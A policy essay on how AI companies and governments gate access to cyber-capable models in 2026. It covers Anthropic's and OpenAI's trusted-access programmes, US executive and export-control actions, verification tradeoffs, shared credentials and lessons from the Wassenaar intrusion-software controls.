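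OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security vendors, firms that manage security for many clients, and programmes backed by CISA, the US cyberdefence agency. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to go further and pay for engineers to work inside these organisations. They cite a US programme spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly treats trusted access as useful when defenders can also prioritise and repair flaws quickly.

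### The case against gates

Clem Delangue of Hugging Face and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, have both argued that restrictions hold back defenders while their opponents use other tools. Sacks made the argument again in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. He wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules", as The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported.

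This argument would be decisive if attackers had equally good unrestricted models, because refusals would then hinder only defenders. But the hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied used Claude even though they also had DeepSeek, so attackers evidently still lose something when they lose access to the best commercial models. Kimi K3's result also may not have come from a cybersecurity test.

The argument gets stronger for each ability as open-weight models catch up. A company could therefore set an end date for each restriction, or promise to drop it once a freely downloadable model passes the same test. At present, defenders have to wait for the company to decide that a rule is no longer needed.

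### Researchers whom identity checks exclude

Researchers in countries that OpenAI doesn't support can't join Daybreak, however good their work is. After the US export directive of June 2026, even researchers in allied countries had reason to worry. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls that assess users' nationality. Under such controls, a researcher could pass every identity and skill check and still be refused because of their nationality.

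Anthropic included organisations from more than 15 countries in its June expansion. But Louise Marie Hurel argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, that unpredictable American restrictions push other governments towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If that happens, American companies won't be able to see the work of researchers who switch to those models, or stop any misuse.

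Both companies ask individuals for identity verification, so a researcher who works under a pseudonym has to trust the company with a legal name. That could be dangerous for someone whose government punishes people for reporting security flaws. A company could instead check that the applicant controls an account with years of credited discoveries. That might be better evidence of skill than a passport, but it would make the researcher harder to hold accountable, because the company couldn't sue someone it knew only by a pseudonym. This tradeoff seems reasonable for malware analysis but much less so for tools that write exploits.

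Newcomers can join Anthropic's lowest tier but will have trouble moving up, because much of the evidence for the higher tiers comes from past work. Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it rejects or where they live, so outsiders can't tell how many good researchers these rules exclude.

### Companies that control their rivals' access

Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans customers' code and suggests repairs, and it also decides which other security companies may use its strongest models. This gives it a reason to favour its own product. It could do so without refusing anyone, for example by approving a rival's managed service a few weeks late.

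There appears to be no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this. Glasswing's launch partners included security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as well as Google, which develops competing models. Their inclusion weakens the suspicion somewhat, but a small new vendor is easier to leave out than CrowdStrike and less likely to be heard if it complains.

The approved companies gain too. A vendor that can promise to protect customers with a restricted model has an advantage over one that can't, even if the second has better engineers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the US government's trusted partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". But the law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep collaborating with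 the government.

An AI company could reduce the conflict of interest by publishing its criteria and decision times, and by keeping its product team away from access applications. An outside auditor could then compare the company's approval times for competitors with those for other applicants.

### What governments do now

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spy agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order describes this as voluntary and doesn't authorise mandatory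 licensing of model releases. It also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools.

Ten days later, the government used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts.

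The government lifted the export controls after Anthropic agreed to take steps against cyber misuse, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the goal more broadly, as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. His description gives other companies little guidance on what to change to avoid the same treatment.

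OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government was approving each customer and that there were about 20 partners at launch. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. It added that it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

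In July, CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and said companies took part voluntarily. Both accounts may be partly true, because a company whose best model has just been shut down for more than two weeks will be reluctant to decline a voluntary request.

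By August, the government had agreed on a framework with the leading developers but did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework appeared to leave out open-weight models and that the names of the trusted partners were secret. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) added that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

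Under Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, with help from independent experts. Hurel contrasts this published legal basis with the secret American threshold. However, these powers are for the regulator's own access and wouldn't get a European hospital access to Daybreak.

The UK government mainly tests models. AISI runs its own cyber ranges and helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Britain appears to have no rule on which defenders may use a restricted model, so British defenders depend on the companies and, increasingly, on the US government for access.

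### Whether governments would choose better

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the US government should lead, because it has classified intelligence about attackers and knows which systems its essential services depend on. An AI company could easily overlook an obscure contractor whose software runs in many power stations. They add that federal agencies maintain software of their own that no commercial partner is responsible for fixing. They want the government to negotiate access for its agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators before new models arrive.

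The government's record so far gives some reason to doubt that it would decide well. It was slow to equip CISA, one of its own main defenders, which protects civilian government networks. CISA got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, about two months after Glasswing began, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In the June directive, the government also acted on a technique that reproduced what weaker models could already do.

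The choice of agency is also controversial. The NSA plays a key part in the testing programme, and its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency both defends government systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan).

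Others object to the voluntary arrangement for opposite reasons. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called on Congress to make the protections mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A published law could partly address both complaints, because companies would know what the government may demand and a court could check whether it had gone too far. An organisation left off the list can't use the executive order to challenge its exclusion, because the order explicitly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

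### The 2025 proposal for differential access

The idea of giving defenders better tools than attackers predates these programmes. In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, called it "differential access" and suggested small coalitions between AI developers and companies such as Apple and CrowdStrike, which both became Glasswing partners a year later. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches. The table groups examples by those definitions, but the examples aren't from IAPS.

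| Approach | Suitable for | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk abilities, offered widely and actively encouraged | Source-code searches on Opus 5 |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk abilities, with controls and priority for some defenders | Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access |
| Deny by Default | Higher-risk abilities, for selected defenders only | Glasswing at its launch, GPT-6 Cyber |

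This helps explain why people arguing for "open" and "closed" access often talk past each other. One company can reasonably use all three approaches for different abilities of the same model. IAPS also wants developers to help defenders under every approach, including the strictest, so a company that blocks attackers would still need to help hospitals defend themselves. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* extends the proposal to governments.

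The proposal still leaves the developer to judge how risky an ability is and which defenders matter most. Hurel asks who should set the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. She worries that without a common standard, a government can put pressure on each company separately.

### Rules that several companies could share

One option is a legal duty to know the customer, like the one banks have. A law could require every AI company to verify people who want high-risk cyber capabilities and watch for suspicious activity afterwards. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required cloud computing providers to verify foreign customers. A law for AI companies would stop careless ones from winning business by skipping the checks, but it wouldn't cover people who run open-weight models at home.

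Penalties would need to be designed carefully, because if a government fines companies for admitting criminals but not for refusing honest people, the cheapest policy is to refuse anyone unusual. Banks have responded to money-laundering rules by dropping whole groups of customers, such as charities that work in war zones. An AI company facing such fines might well reject every small foreign security-testing firm.

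Portable credentials would let a defender pass one check and use the result with several companies. Hugging Face could have used one in July, when it had a problem with Anthropic's models and OpenAI's programme later admitted it. But companies that share a check also share its mistakes. Suppose three companies each approve 80% of honest defenders and 4% of attackers, as in the earlier invented example, and their errors are independent.

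| Outcome | Three separate checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest defender approved by all three | 51% | 80% |
| Honest defender refused by all three | 0.8% | 20% |
| Attacker approved by at least one | 11.5% | 4% |
| Attacker approved by all three | 0.006% | 4% |

A check shared by several companies makes it harder for an attacker to find one with weak screening, and it saves most defenders from applying to each company separately. But someone wrongly refused is shut out of every company that requires the check, and an attacker who steals a credential can use it at all of them. Separate checks could also shut someone out everywhere, since the companies might all reject the same applicant because of their country, so the difference in wrongful exclusion is smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. A sensible version would let companies accept the shared credential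 but also admit people who lack it.

Applicants have a greater need for a way to appeal when more companies rely on the same decision. An independent panel could examine confidential evidence that a company won't show the applicant, then order a new review by someone else. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. If that body also chose the projects' participants, a different body would have to hear appeals.

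Published error rates would show whether the safeguards and verification were working. Each company could run the same set of harmless and harmful requests through an ordinary account and a verified one, then publish how often its safeguards blocked the harmless requests and allowed the harmful ones. It could also publish how many applicants it refused to verify, by country and type of applicant, how many of those decisions it later reversed, and known cases of misuse by verified users. These figures would reveal little to attackers as long as the test requests stayed secret.

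Hurel accepts that agreeing on such standards takes time, and proposes starting with a common vocabulary, basic disclosure and published criteria, leaving formal standards for later. That seems practical, because a company can publish its rejection rate without waiting for its competitors to agree.

### What happened with export controls on hacking tools

Governments have tried to restrict dual-use cybersecurity work before. In December 2013, the roughly 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to extend those controls to tools and technology for "intrusion software". They were mainly worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

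The wording also covered ordinary research. A researcher may have to send a working exploit abroad to explain a flaw to its maker, and in May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring a licence for such exports to every country except Canada. Even showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office can legally count as an export. The department received almost 300 comments, many warning about the effect on research and incident response, and withdrew the plan to reconsider it.

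There is no good public count of legitimate researchers who were wrongly refused a licence, and such a count would have missed much of the harm, since people gave up before applying. In 2015, for example, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complexity. AI companies should expect some defenders to give up before applying for verification too, so a low rejection rate would not prove that their programmes treat defenders well.

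Negotiators eventually fixed much of the problem by exempting activities instead of vetting more people. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. The United States published its own revised rule in October 2021, which made a broad exception for legitimate cybersecurity exports but kept tighter limits for certain governments and destinations.

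Anthropic similarly let everyone search source code on Opus 5, so programmers no longer have to prove anything to do that work. The same approach could cover incident response, where victims have no time to apply. Attackers would abuse some exemptions, so companies would still need to vet users for work such as writing exploits. Companies would also have to correct mistakes much faster than the export authorities did. The first international fix took four years. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would double about ten times in that period.
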